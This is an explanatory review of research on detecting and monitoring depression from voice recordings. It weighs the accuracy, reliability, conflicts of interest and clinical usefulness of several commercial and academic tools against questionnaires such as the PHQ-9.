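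Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, used a stronger reference standard. Clinicians used the MINI interview to confirm that, of the 74 Brazilians in the test group, 33 had major depression and 41 had no mental disorder. The models used only sound. They were trained on a different group of 86 people and a different kind of speech, which makes the test more demanding than most. In the training group, patients supplied voice messages they had sent to their doctors while unwell, and healthy volunteers chose everyday messages of their own. People in the test group described their past week and counted from one to ten.

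The best model for the women's accounts of their week was right for 33 of 36 women, or 92%. The best for men was right for 27 of 36, or 75%. These figures are too high for several reasons. The researchers tried seven models and reported the best for each sex and task. They describe each model's cut-off as the one that best separated the two groups, so they seem to have chosen it using the test recordings. They also excluded smokers, people with chronic respiratory disease and people who snored, and compared patients only with people in good mental health.

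Unlike Kintsugi's, this gap between the sexes would not close with separate thresholds. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.93 for women with the best model and at most 0.76 for men. Otani and colleagues mention social norms that discourage men from expressing emotion, but their training data included only eight depressed men, which may be enough to explain the gap. The interval for the men's AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.91, so the true gap could be much smaller. The gap narrowed when participants counted from one to ten, with AUCs of 0.88 for women and 0.80 for men.

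The third study, *Voice biomarkers of perinatal depression* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2025), is a pilot that surveyed 446 women about 22 weeks into pregnancy and asked them whether society is getting better or worse. Only 112 recordings, a quarter, were clean enough to use. The model used words as well as sound, and its main test had 20 people, 15 of them with an EPDS total of 10 or more. It classified 12 of those 15 and 4 of the other 5 correctly. The paper reports a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 28% to 99%. The model was right for 16 women, one more than if it had labelled all 20 depressed.

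About 73% of the women reported smoking or vaping at least occasionally. That rate is implausibly high for pregnant women, which makes it doubtful that everyone in the paid online panel answered truthfully. Wiley and colleagues excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts and removed the self-harm question from both questionnaires, so the study does not show how well the tool works for the women at greatest risk. They describe the study as a feasibility test and call for validation on larger datasets.

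| Study | Input | Reference standard | People tested | Sensitivity / specificity | Company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues | Sound | PHQ-9 | 4,456 (3,536 with a result) | 71% / 74% | Three of five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares |
| Abramenko and colleagues | Sound, including traces of words | PHQ-9 | 5,353 | 71% / 71% | All three authors worked for Kintsugi |
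| Videra Health | Words and sound | EPDS | 275 | 84% / 77% | Videra built the model and ran the study |
| Otani and colleagues, past week | Sound | MINI interview | 36 women, 36 men | Women 93% / 90%, men 75% / 75% | Infinity Doctors funded six authors |
| Wiley and colleagues | Words and sound | EPDS without the self-harm question | 20 | 80% / 80% | nurtur health funded the survey |

The two largest tests had the lowest accuracy for mixed groups of men and women. Part of the difference is real, because Videra's model analyzed words as well as sound, its speakers answered a question about feelings, and the Brazilian patients were clearly ill. The rest may be due to chance variation in small tests and selective publication. Accuracy is likely to be closer to 70% when a tool analyzes only the sound of neutral conversation.

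### Who ran the tests

People with a stake in the product took part in every study in the table. Mazur and colleagues include two University of Arkansas psychiatry researchers who declared no conflicts, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, but Kintsugi had full control of the data and of the decision to submit the paper. *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* (Byford, 2026) reports that Infinity Doctors, the Brazilian company where Otani works, supported six of the WhatsApp study's authors. The corresponding author of the perinatal pilot is chief science officer of nurtur health.

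Company researchers choose the cut-offs, the exclusions and the headline figure, and each choice can add a few points to the reported accuracy. Their work can still be honest, and these researchers disclosed their ties and several of their studies' weaknesses. Videra Health (2026) says it "built, deployed, and independently validated" its postpartum measure, but a company cannot independently validate its own product. Peer reviewers check a paper, but they do not rerun the test on new patients.

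Nobody outside Kintsugi appears to have published a test of DAM, although anyone can download it. Kintsugi has released the model's scores for 7,034 test recordings, along with each speaker's PHQ-9 answers, age, gender, ethnicity, income and preferred language. Researchers could use this data to calculate accuracy by gender, age or both, but they could not verify the scores, because Kintsugi withheld the audio for privacy. A more convincing but harder test would be to run the model on recordings that Kintsugi never had, preferably from people with an interview diagnosis.

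*Digital Content-Free Speech Analysis Tool to Measure Affective Distress in Mental Health* tested VoiceSense, a commercial system, on 163 people and found a high correlation between its scores and the PHQ-9. But all of the participants had some degree of depression, so the study can't show how often the tool would flag healthy people. In *Voice Analysis and Deep Learning for Detecting Mental Disorders in Pregnant Women*, the university researchers Ooba, Maki and Masuyama (2024) found no significant difference in AUC between the EPDS and a voice model they had built, which was not on sale.

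Kintsugi's pivotal study could have settled part of this because it used a SCID interview as its reference standard. MedPath lists plans to analyse accuracy by age, race and ethnicity. The list is open-ended but does not include sex, where the earlier study found its clearest gap.

### Languages and accents

Kintsugi has published accuracy figures only for English. Its slides for FDA advisers called the product "language-agnostic" while the pivotal study was enrolling only English speakers. The finding that DAM depends partly on words makes this claim even less plausible, at least for products built like DAM, because there is no reason to expect a model that has learned what depressed Americans say about their hobbies to work in Spanish.

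Accents are almost as poorly covered. Both large studies recruited in North America, and neither gives results by accent or first language. Hispanic participants made up 17% of DAM's data, but they all spoke English for the recording. Accuracy is unknown for English speakers in Britain, India, Nigeria or Australia, and Kintsugi warns of possible bias by accent. Kintsugi's data include preferred language, which would allow a first check on Americans who normally speak another language.

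The WhatsApp models cover Brazilian Portuguese but not the European variety, which sounds different. Researchers have found signs of depression in the speech of people who speak other languages. Cortal (2026) grouped voices into clusters that were associated with PHQ-9 totals in a French sample and with clinicians' diagnoses in Italian and Chinese samples, with a weaker, exploratory result in Spanish. Rojo, Zaldua and colleagues analysed both the words and the sound of speech in a study of 80 Spanish-speaking patients and 71 healthy people. Neither study gives the sensitivity or specificity of a product on sale, so a clinic that serves Spanish, Arabic or Hindi speakers would not know in advance how often such a tool is wrong.

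## Severity scores and change over time in one person

A clinician treating depression needs to know how severe it is and whether it is improving. Most screening tools give a yes-or-no result, which can't show this. A patient whose PHQ-9 total falls from 24 to 12 has improved a great deal but still counts as positive. Monitoring therefore requires a tool that estimates the total itself.

Researchers judge severity estimates mainly by two measures. The first, mean absolute error, is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. If three people score 4, 10 and 16 and a tool predicts 7, 10 and 13, the errors are 3, 0 and 3 points, so the mean absolute error is 2. This measure is easy to interpret, but it can make a tool look more accurate than it is when everyone's score is similar. In a group where all scores lie between 8 and 12, a tool that always predicted 10 would never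 be off by more than 2 points.

The concordance correlation coefficient corrects for this:

concordance = 2 × covariance of predicted and actual scores ÷ (variance of predicted + variance of actual + (mean predicted − mean actual)²)

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Concordance is 1 only if every prediction is exactly right, and 0 if the tool gives everyone the same score. In the example, the variances are 24 and 6, the covariance is 12 and both means are 10, so concordance is 24/30, or 0.8. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because it doesn't account for the tool's scores spanning only half the true range.

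### The Highmark and Ellipsis Health calls

The largest test of a severity score on real clinical conversations comes from Highmark Health, an American health insurer and care provider, and Ellipsis Health, which makes voice software. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry et al., 2025) used 2,007 recorded calls between case managers and health plan members, one per member. In each call, the case manager had read the PHQ-9 questions aloud. Ellipsis staff covered that part of the audio with white noise and deleted it from the transcript. The model then predicted the PHQ-8 total from the rest.

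Ellipsis adjusted its model on 1,336 of the calls. Highmark withheld the scores for the other 671 until Ellipsis had handed over its predictions. This guarded against tuning on test data, which inflates many results in this field. On these blind calls, concordance was 0.54 and the mean absolute error was 4.06 points. The AUC was 0.81 at the usual cut-off of 10 and ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 across four cut-offs (the abstract gives the top of the range as 0.83). Sensitivity and specificity at 10 were both 72%, similar to Kintsugi's screening results.

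Karlin and colleagues note that an error of 4.06 is smaller than the 5-point width of a PHQ-8 severity band, but a person with a true total of 12, in the moderate band, could still easily come out as 8 (mild) or 16 (moderately severe). A more useful comparison is with a program that ignores the call and gives everyone the average total. The totals had a standard deviation of 6.0, so if they followed a bell curve, that program would be wrong by an average of 6.0 × √(2/π), or about 4.8 points. The real totals were spread a little more evenly than a bell curve, which would push the figure towards 5. The model's error was therefore only 15% to 20% smaller than that program's.

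The error matters even more for tracking a patient. Clinicians usually count a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. If the model's errors on two calls were bell-shaped and unrelated, a patient whose depression had not changed would appear to move by 5 points or more about half the time. The errors may be related, though. A naturally slow talker might get too high a score on both calls, and subtracting one score from the other would cancel that error. The study had only one call per person, so it can't be used to estimate how much would cancel.

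The model also combines an acoustic part, built on wav2vec 2.0, with a part that analyses the transcript, and Karlin and colleagues give no result for either alone. The transcript included the case manager's words. A case manager who has just heard a high total may go on to talk about therapy or crisis lines, so the model could have learned from that reaction, as text models learned from the interviewer's prompts in DAIC-WOZ. Behavioural-health staff made 84% of the blind calls, so most of the conversations were probably about mental health anyway.

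Accuracy varied among members. Karlin and colleagues grouped them by a social vulnerability index, which scores the area where a person lives on 16 factors such as poverty and housing.

| Social vulnerability | People in blind set | Concordance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 150 | 0.61 | 3.83 |
| Low to moderate | 306 | 0.54 | 4.04 |
| Moderate to high | 162 | 0.47 | 4.18 |
| Highest | 51 | 0.44 | 4.57 |

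The highest group is small, but the results worsen from each group to the next. The paper still describes performance as consistent across subgroups, partly because it reports the same AUC (0.81) for all eleven subgroups in the blind set. Eleven different sets of people would almost never produce identical AUCs, so this figure is probably the overall result repeated.

In 42 calls, the model's estimate was at least two severity bands away from the questionnaire score. Five therapists who knew neither score listened to these calls, and their ratings were consistent with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the questionnaire scores. But the therapists heard the same conversations that the model had analysed, so the same things would have misled them, such as a patient who sounded cheerful.

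Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, report a similar result for another model that uses words and sound, from the London company thymia. Participants read a text aloud and then talked about their recent mood. In people whose data were not used to build the model, the AUC for depression was 0.84, but the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-8 totals was only 0.55. A tool can therefore sort people into two groups fairly well and still be poor at placing them on a scale. Of the eight symptoms, the model detected low mood best (AUC 0.80) and poor concentration worst (0.67).

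Results for sound alone are scarcer and weaker. Uy and colleagues describe a study by Vilenchik and colleagues in which a voice-only model was only modestly more accurate than a simple baseline in an unselected clinical sample. Its accuracy rose substantially only after the researchers limited the sample to people at either extreme of a distress scale. A severity score also has to work in the middle of the scale, where most patients are.

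### Why a good score across people may not track one person

A model trained on thousands of people, each recorded once, learns how depressed speakers differ from other speakers, but its training data have no examples of how one person's voice changes with recovery. Suppose Ben has always paused for a long time between phrases, and people who pause like this tend to be depressed. The model predicts a severity score of 14 for him, which is correct. Six months later he has recovered and his true score is 4, but he still pauses as he always did, and the model still predicts 14.

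A fast talker who slows down may be relapsing even if she still speaks faster than the average healthy person. A tool could detect the change by comparing her with her own earlier recordings, but not by comparing her only with other people.

A monitoring tool needs two properties that a single round of testing can't measure. Test–retest reliability is how closely repeated scores agree when the person's condition has not changed. Sensitivity to change is how far the score moves when the condition does change. A tool can have either property without the other. For example, a program that recognised a patient's voice and gave that patient a score of 14 every time would have perfect test–retest reliability but be useless for monitoring.

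Researchers usually express test–retest reliability as an intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation between repeats)

An ICC of 1 means that repeats agree exactly. At 0, two scores from one person are no more alike than scores from two strangers, and an estimate can even fall below 0 if they happen to be less alike. The ICC also determines how large a change has to be before it stands out from the noise:

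smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

For a tool with an ICC of 0.70 and the 6-point spread of the Highmark totals, this comes to about 9 points. Smaller changes could easily be noise. Averaging four recordings at each time point would halve this to about 4.6 points if the noise in each recording were independent.

### An independent test of Cigna's stress tool

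Few companies publish test–retest figures, and outsiders have rarely checked. One exception is the StressWaves Test, a free online tool from the insurer Cigna that uses the sound and words of at least a minute of speech to rate psychological stress. Although it doesn't measure depression, it works in much the same way as depression tools. Cigna described it as "clinical grade" and suitable for regular check-ins.

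Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, had 60 adults take the tool's stress test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room with the same headset. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was −0.106, so a person's first score did not usefully predict the second. The tool also sorts people into low, moderate and high stress, and agreement between the two attempts was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.176). The average of each person's two scores had a correlation of only 0.200 with the Perceived Stress Scale, an established questionnaire, which was not statistically significant.

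All but one of the participants answered a different question the second time, which may account for some of the disagreement. But Cigna let users choose their question, so anyone who came back for a check-in would have had the same problem. With 60 people, the margin of error around the ICC is roughly 0.25 either way, which still leaves it far below the 0.75 that the researchers took as the standard for a clinical test.

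### Sonde's four-week study

Sonde Health, an American company, tried to reduce the noise by collecting many recordings from each person. Its app scored 30-second voice journals on eight measures, including jitter, pitch variability, speech rate and pause length, and averaged them into a "Mental Fitness" score from 0 to 100. The score used no machine learning and did not depend on what people said. Over four weeks, 104 outpatients of a mental health practice in Pittsburgh made 1,336 recordings, and they filled in a symptom questionnaire at the start and end.

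The researchers matched each questionnaire with either the nearest recording or a weighted average of all recordings made within two weeks of it. The table shows how many of the 177 questionnaires in each band indicated moderate or severe depressive symptoms.

| App's label | Nearest recording | Two-week average |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent (80–100) | 17 of 51 (33%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| Good (70–79) | 48 of 99 (48%) | 58 of 126 (46%) |
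| Pay attention (0–69) | 16 of 27 (59%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |

People in the lowest band were 1.78 times as likely to have moderate or severe depression as those in the highest band when scored on one recording, and 2.60 times as likely when their scores were averaged. So the score carries some information about depression, and repeated recording seems to help, though the improvement depends largely on 17 questionnaires in the lowest band. Averaging also moved most people into the middle band, where the rate of depression was the same as in the whole group (46%), so they learned nothing from their score. Users might also find it odd that nearly a third of people whose mental fitness was rated "excellent" were moderately or severely depressed.

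The four-week study provides little evidence about change. About three-quarters of participants stayed in the same severity category throughout. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell what a change in one person's score meant clinically, and they planned a 12-week extension to examine this. Four of them worked for Sonde and held shares in it, and another was chief medical officer of the company behind the questionnaire.

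### Voices during treatment

Treatment studies offer a better chance to observe change, because some patients recover while others don't. Mundt, Vogel and colleagues (2012), in *Vocal acoustic biomarkers of depression severity and treatment response*, followed 105 adults with major depression through four weeks of a randomised, double-blind trial. The patients took either the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo, and telephoned an automated system to count, recite the alphabet and read a passage aloud (*Listen Closely to Patient's Voice*, Psychiatric News, 2012). About 60% of those on sertraline and 40% on placebo responded. Responders' speech changed significantly, while patients who did not improve showed smaller changes or changes in the opposite direction. The results agreed with the team's earlier study of 35 patients. Pfizer paid for part of the work.

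According to Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity in Patients*, responders in the 2012 trial paused less and spoke faster, but non-responders also spoke somewhat faster by the end. Practice may explain part of this, since people read a passage more fluently the third time. Results for pitch depended on the kind of speech. In the earlier study of 35 patients, those who improved varied their pitch more when reading aloud. Other researchers later analysed conversational recordings of the same patients and found instead that less varied pitch went with milder depression.

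Wadle and colleagues then tested the question far more intensively in inpatients in Mannheim, Germany, who were undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, in which patients stay awake for about 36 hours. The therapy can lift depression within a day, but the benefit usually disappears after the next proper sleep, so researchers can observe improvement and relapse within days. Patients rated their symptoms on a phone two or three times a day and recorded 10 to 20 seconds of speech about how they felt. The analysis covered 22 patients and 716 recordings, about 32 per patient, and made comparisons only within each patient.

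In the Mannheim study, patients paused longer and spoke more slowly when they felt more depressed, as expected, but their pitch varied more. The links were real but tiny, with pitch variability, pauses and speech rate together explaining about 2% of the variation in depression scores. Sonde's app treats varied pitch as a healthy sign, so if the Mannheim result holds for its users, that part of their score would get worse as they recovered.

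Wadle and colleagues also measured how much of each feature's variation occurred within one person. The share was 64% for pauses, 43% for speech rate and 34% for pitch variability. Pitch variability is thus largely a stable trait of the speaker, while pauses can reflect more of a change in mood, though some of their variation will be noise. In an exploratory analysis, loudness had the strongest link with depression of any feature, with patients speaking more quietly when they felt worse. But *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth* (2026), a study of young people's voice diaries, found that louder speech was associated with a lower chance of remission.

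### How long patients take to answer

The most consistent candidate is speech latency, the silence between the end of a question and the start of the patient's answer. Cohen, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating speech latencies during structured psychiatric interviews as an automated objective measure*, measured it in 1,352 recorded interviews with 274 people from a six-week, seven-country drug trial for bipolar depression. Latency fell as symptoms improved and explained nearly 20% of the variance in who reached remission, far more than the share of variance in momentary mood explained by the three features in Mannheim. The AUC for telling apart people with and without current depression was above 0.85. ISCTM's *Defining and Standardizing Vocal Biomarker Outcomes Working Group* (2026), a set of slides from a society of clinical-trial specialists, reports a test–retest ICC of 0.67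 to 0.70 for latency and describes it as moderate.

The recordings came from the same interviews in which clinicians rated the patients' depression on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS). Long silences may lead a clinician to give a higher score, since the scale includes an item on how sad the patient appears. Some of the agreement between latency and severity could therefore reflect the effect of the silences on the ratings. Recording a separate conversation and having a clinician who did not hear it rate the patient would remove this problem.

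Siegel, Szabo and colleagues (2024), in *Enrichment using speech latencies improves treatment effect size in a clinical trial*, used data from the same trial to test whether latency could help select participants. Among the 172 people who had been slow to answer before treatment, those on the drug improved significantly more than those on placebo. Among the 102 with normal latencies, both the drug and placebo groups improved more, with no clear difference between them. Excluding these 102 raised the measured effect of the drug by 52% at one dose and 100% at the other. But the researchers did this analysis after the trial had ended and set the cut-off using recordings from later in the same trial, so the gain may be smaller in a new trial.

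The ISCTM group has agreed on only one use, selecting trial participants (enrichment), ahead of any approach to the FDA. In its slides, the group calls the evidence for latency as a marker of treatment response "limited". Commercial interests are common here too. The group's co-chair, Alex Cohen, led the latency study and is part owner of a company that sells such measurements. Mark Opler of Clario, who wrote the editorial *Voice of the Patient*, is an author of both trial papers.

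### Following patients for longer

Very few studies follow patients for the months or years that monitoring in a clinic would last. Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, interviewed 92 patients with bipolar disorder in Seoul up to five times over a year. They trained a model to detect a return to moderate or severe depression from changes in the sound and words of each patient's speech since the previous visit. The model's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for a model that used only age and sex. There were only 24 such relapses in 212 follow-up visits, so the margin of error for the speech model's AUC is roughly 0.12 either way. Psychiatrists also adjusted medicines between visits, and 89% of patients took antipsychotics at the start, so some changes in voice may have reflected a new prescription.

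Only 43 of the 92 patients came to the last visit. Dropout is also a risk for the VOICE-DEP pilot in Spain, whose protocol Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 25 patients, so each one who leaves removes up to 4% of the patient data. The pilot will pair repeated recordings with clinicians' ratings, which the field has lacked, but it will record the comparison group of 50 healthy people only once. It therefore won't show how much a voice varies from month to month in someone whose mood is stable, and without that figure it will be hard to tell which changes in a patient's voice are larger than normal. The researchers plan to treat the pilot's accuracy figures as exploratory.

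## What a positive result means in a clinic

A doctor who sees a positive voice score needs to know how likely it is that the patient is depressed. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), which depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who are not depressed:

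PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

If a practice ran Kintsugi's earlier model on 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, the model would flag about 71 of the 100 depressed patients and 239 of the other 900. This assumes the 71.3% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity that the company measured in online volunteers.

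| Per 1,000 patients | Voice tool | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 71 | 85 |
| Depressed, missed | 29 | 15 |
| Not depressed, wrongly flagged | 239 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 23% | 39% |
| Negative predictive value | 96% | 98% |

More than three-quarters of the voice tool's positive results would be wrong. The tool would be right in 96% of its negative results, but 90% of the patients were not depressed in the first place, so a negative score only lowers a patient's chance of depression from 10% to about 4%.

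Mazur and colleagues reported a much higher positive predictive value of 69.3% for the same model. Nearly all of the difference comes from prevalence, because just over 45% of their volunteers scored above the PHQ-9 cut-off. They acknowledge that only 8.6% of Americans have a major depressive episode in a given year and that their recruitment methods may have attracted depressed people. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the predictive value would be 40% in a clinic where one patient in five is depressed and 12% where one in twenty is.

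Even this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population. Annals of Family Medicine, which published the study, asked readers in a discussion guide to consider spectrum bias, the change in a test's accuracy when the mix of mild and severe cases changes. A practice with many borderline patients would probably see more false positives and false negatives.

Results from real consultations are closer to the 1,000-patient example than to Kintsugi's 69%. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues analysed the words, not the sound, of 1,108 primary care visits recorded in the Seattle area between 2002 and 2006 (*Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, 2026). In 253 of the visits (23%), the patient had a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more. The best model flagged 74% of these patients, but only 40% of all the patients it flagged had a score that high. The share with major depression would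 be lower still, since many people who score 10 or more don't have it.

### When acting on the score does more good than harm

Whether a 23% chance of depression justifies a referral depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary referral. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Here n is the number of people tested and t is the referral threshold, the chance of depression at which a clinician would be undecided about referring. A clinician with a threshold of 10% would accept nine unnecessary referrals to find one depressed patient, while one with a threshold of 25% would accept only three. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a tool with a negative net benefit does more harm than good by the clinician's own standard.

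At a threshold of 10%, the voice tool's net benefit is 0.0713 − 0.2385 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.045, which is equivalent to finding 45 depressed people per 1,000 with no false alarms.

| Policy | Net benefit, threshold 10% | Net benefit, threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | −0.200 |
| Refer those the voice tool flags | 0.045 | −0.008 |
| Refer those the PHQ-9 flags | 0.070 | 0.040 |

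The referral threshold is the chance of depression at which a clinician would refer a patient. The voice tool is better than referring nobody only if this threshold is below 23%, the tool's positive predictive value. Below about 4%, referring everyone is better than using the tool, because even patients who test negative have a 4% chance of depression. The PHQ-9 remains useful up to a threshold of 39%.

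A clinician whose psychiatric service has a long waiting list might well want more than a 23% chance of depression before referring a patient. A much lower chance would justify a questionnaire, which takes only a few minutes. The voice score is therefore better suited to prompting a quick next step than a referral. But if that step is quick enough, the practice might as well offer it to everyone, and the voice tool is then worth using only where that is impractical.

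### Before, after or instead of a questionnaire

Combining the two tests requires knowing how often they agree. Kintsugi measured its tool against the PHQ-9, not a diagnosis. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the tool flags 364 of the 1,000 patients. Of those 364, 157 are also positive on the PHQ-9, but only 65 (18%) are depressed. The table uses these less favorable counts and leaves out anything a clinician would notice unaided.

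| Use of the voice score | Questionnaires | Full assessments | Depressed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: PHQ-9 for everyone | 1,000 | 220 | 15 |
| Alone | 0 | 364 | 35 |
| Before: PHQ-9 only for those flagged | 364 | 157 | 39 |
| After: to confirm a positive PHQ-9 | 1,000 | 157 | 39 |
| After: to recheck a negative PHQ-9 | 1,000 | 427 | 11 |

Compared with giving everyone the PHQ-9, using the voice score first saves 636 questionnaires and 63 assessments but misses 24 more depressed people. Using it to confirm positive questionnaires misses just as many and saves no questionnaires. Using it to recheck negative questionnaires finds four more depressed people but requires 207 more assessments, or about 50 for each person found. Even if the tool corrected some of the questionnaire's mistakes, as in the most favourable pattern considered earlier, it would take about 23 assessments to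 find each additional person.

Very short questionnaires do this filtering better. According to the USPSTF evidence review, the two-question PHQ-2 identifies 91% of people with major depression and correctly rules out 67% of those without it. It would flag 388 of the 1,000, about as many as the voice tool, but miss nine depressed people instead of 35. In *Utilizing a Smartphone Application for Perinatal Depression Screening and Care Linkages* (2026), a study of women who had recently given birth, a single question about mood had a sensitivity of 65.7% and a specificity of 92.6% when compared with the Edinburgh scale. The voice tool's remaining advantage is that patients don't have to answer questions, which matters for people who skip forms or understate their symptoms.

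Software could also prompt a clinician during a call or visit, as Karlin and colleagues envisage for conversations like Highmark's. If a doctor recognised half of the 100 depressed patients, and the tool's flags were unrelated to what the doctor noticed, the tool would flag about 32 of the other 50. About 18 would still be missed, even if the doctor followed up every prompt, including 299 about patients who aren't depressed. Doctors who learn that most prompts are wrong may start to ignore them.

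A prompt also has to come early enough to be useful. With only the patient's first 100 or so words, the best model in Chen and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.68, against 0.77 with the whole visit. With only the words of the doctor and other staff, its AUC was 0.74. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors mirror depressed patients' language, but some doctors may have recognised the depression and started talking about it, in which case a prompt would give them no new information.

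### The dispute over screening

Finding more cases is worthwhile only if patients end up better off, and national panels disagree about whether screening achieves that. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, in *Depression in Adults (Update) (2025)*, strongly recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and cut-off score. The recommendation does not cover people with a history of depression or a suspected mental disorder, and the task force still expects clinicians to ask patients about their well-being.

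The panels relied on almost entirely different trials.

| | United States (2023) | Canada (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 17, with 18,437 people | 3, with 3,804 people |
| Comparison group | Unscreened in 4 trials; screened, but with results withheld from clinicians, in 13 | Unscreened |
| Extra care alongside screening | In most trials | The same options had to be open to both groups |
| Main finding | Lower odds of depression after 6 to 12 months (odds ratio 0.60, from 8 trials) | Probably little or no effect in one trial, very uncertain in two |

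An odds ratio of 0.60 is a substantial effect. If 30% of the comparison group were still depressed, about 20% of the screened group would be. But most of the American trials added support to the screening, such as staff training, help with referral or follow-up calls, so the benefit may have come from the extra care.

The trials the Canadian panel reviewed isolate the effect of screening better but cover unusual groups: American patients with recent heart problems (the CODIACS-QoL trial), British patients with osteoarthritis, and mothers in Hong Kong two months after giving birth. The USPSTF excluded the first two as too narrow, so only the Hong Kong trial counted for both panels. The osteoarthritis trial most resembles the use of a voice prompt, because an electronic template reminded doctors to ask about anxiety and depression during the visit. The Canadian panel judged that trial's evidence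 too uncertain to show whether the reminder helped.

Members of the two panels argued the point in *American Family Physician* in July 2026. Stevermer and Cronk (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, defend the American panel's choice of trials as pragmatic. They attribute the strength of the Canadian recommendation to high confidence that screening has little effect. The Canadian panel gives a different reason in its presentation, *Recommendations on screening adults for depression with a screening tool* (2025). It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, but it recommends strongly against new services when their costs are certain and their benefits unproven. Agarwal and Lang (2026), arguing against screening in an article with the same title as Stevermer and Cronk's, add that a few minutes spent on a questionnaire displace other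 care in a 15-minute visit. A voice tool would save those minutes, but clinicians would still have to follow up its false alarms.

In GET.FEEDBACK.GP, a German trial, giving feedback on depression scores without extra care did not reduce the severity of depression after a year. *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which patients at 64 general practices filled in the PHQ-9 in the waiting room. The researchers randomly assigned those who scored 10 or more, and had no recent diagnosis or treatment, to one of three groups. Either the doctor received the result with advice on treatment, or both doctor and patient did, or neither did. In an economic analysis of 987 participants, each kind of feedback had less than a 50% chance of being cost-effective. Written feedback had helped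 patients with coronary heart disease in an earlier trial, DEPSCREEN-INFO, according to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*, but the benefit did not carry over to general practice.

These results are discouraging for a voice tool that only provides a score, since a less accurate score is unlikely to succeed where the PHQ-9 failed. A tool tied to organised treatment would have better prospects, but it would be hard to tell how much the voice analysis contributed.

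No published trial appears to have tested whether giving a voice score to clinicians or patients changes diagnosis, treatment or health. Kintsugi's and Highmark's studies measured only accuracy, and the one randomised trial that Uy and colleagues found did not use voice to guide care.

### Harms of wrong results

False alarms take up clinicians' time and can lead to unnecessary treatment. If each took ten minutes to resolve, those from the voice score used alone would take about 50 hours per 1,000 patients, compared with 22 for the PHQ-9. Some wrongly flagged patients would start antidepressants. The USPSTF review found that newer antidepressants raised the odds of a suicide attempt by 53%, although attempts remained rare, at 0.7% of users over about eight weeks.

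Some evidence suggests that false alarms do less damage than critics fear. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, analysed 948 people in Germany who had scored 10 or more on an online PHQ-9. Some received a standard message about their result, some a message tailored to their answers, and some no result. In each group, between 3.5% and 4.9% of people were diagnosed with depression although a SCID interview had not found major depression. The rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

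The exception was suicidal thoughts, which had worsened after one month in 12.3% of people who got the standard message, 8.1% of those who got the tailored one and 6.4% of those told nothing. The difference was no longer significant after six months. The researchers made about 16 such comparisons, so this result could be due to chance, but it is still a reason for caution with phone apps that show users a generic "signs of depression" label with no professional present.

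A missed case can do harm if the score replaces the doctor's own judgement. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being depressed and the voice tool gives a negative result. Even if the tool is as accurate as Kintsugi reported, the patient still has a 28% chance of being depressed, far too high for the doctor to stop asking questions. A doctor who relied on the score alone would stop, and the patient, told that the test was clear, might not raise the subject again.

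Replacing the PHQ-9 with a voice score would also remove a question about suicide. The questionnaire's ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and in the German online trial anyone who reported them on more than half the days saw advice to seek help urgently. A voice score gives no such warning, and a suicidal patient who screens negative may never be asked about suicide. Whether asking helps is uncertain. The USPSTF considers the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk, and its reviewers found only one trial, of 443 patients, which showed no difference in suicidal thoughts after two weeks. A clinic that adopts a voice tool could still ask the PHQ-9's suicide question.

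The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline, estimates that primary care fails to recognise or misidentifies up to 60% of people with major depression. Treatment works for many of them, and the USPSTF review found that psychological therapy produces a small to moderate improvement in primary care patients. A practice that screens almost nobody could therefore find more depressed patients by using even a mediocre voice tool.

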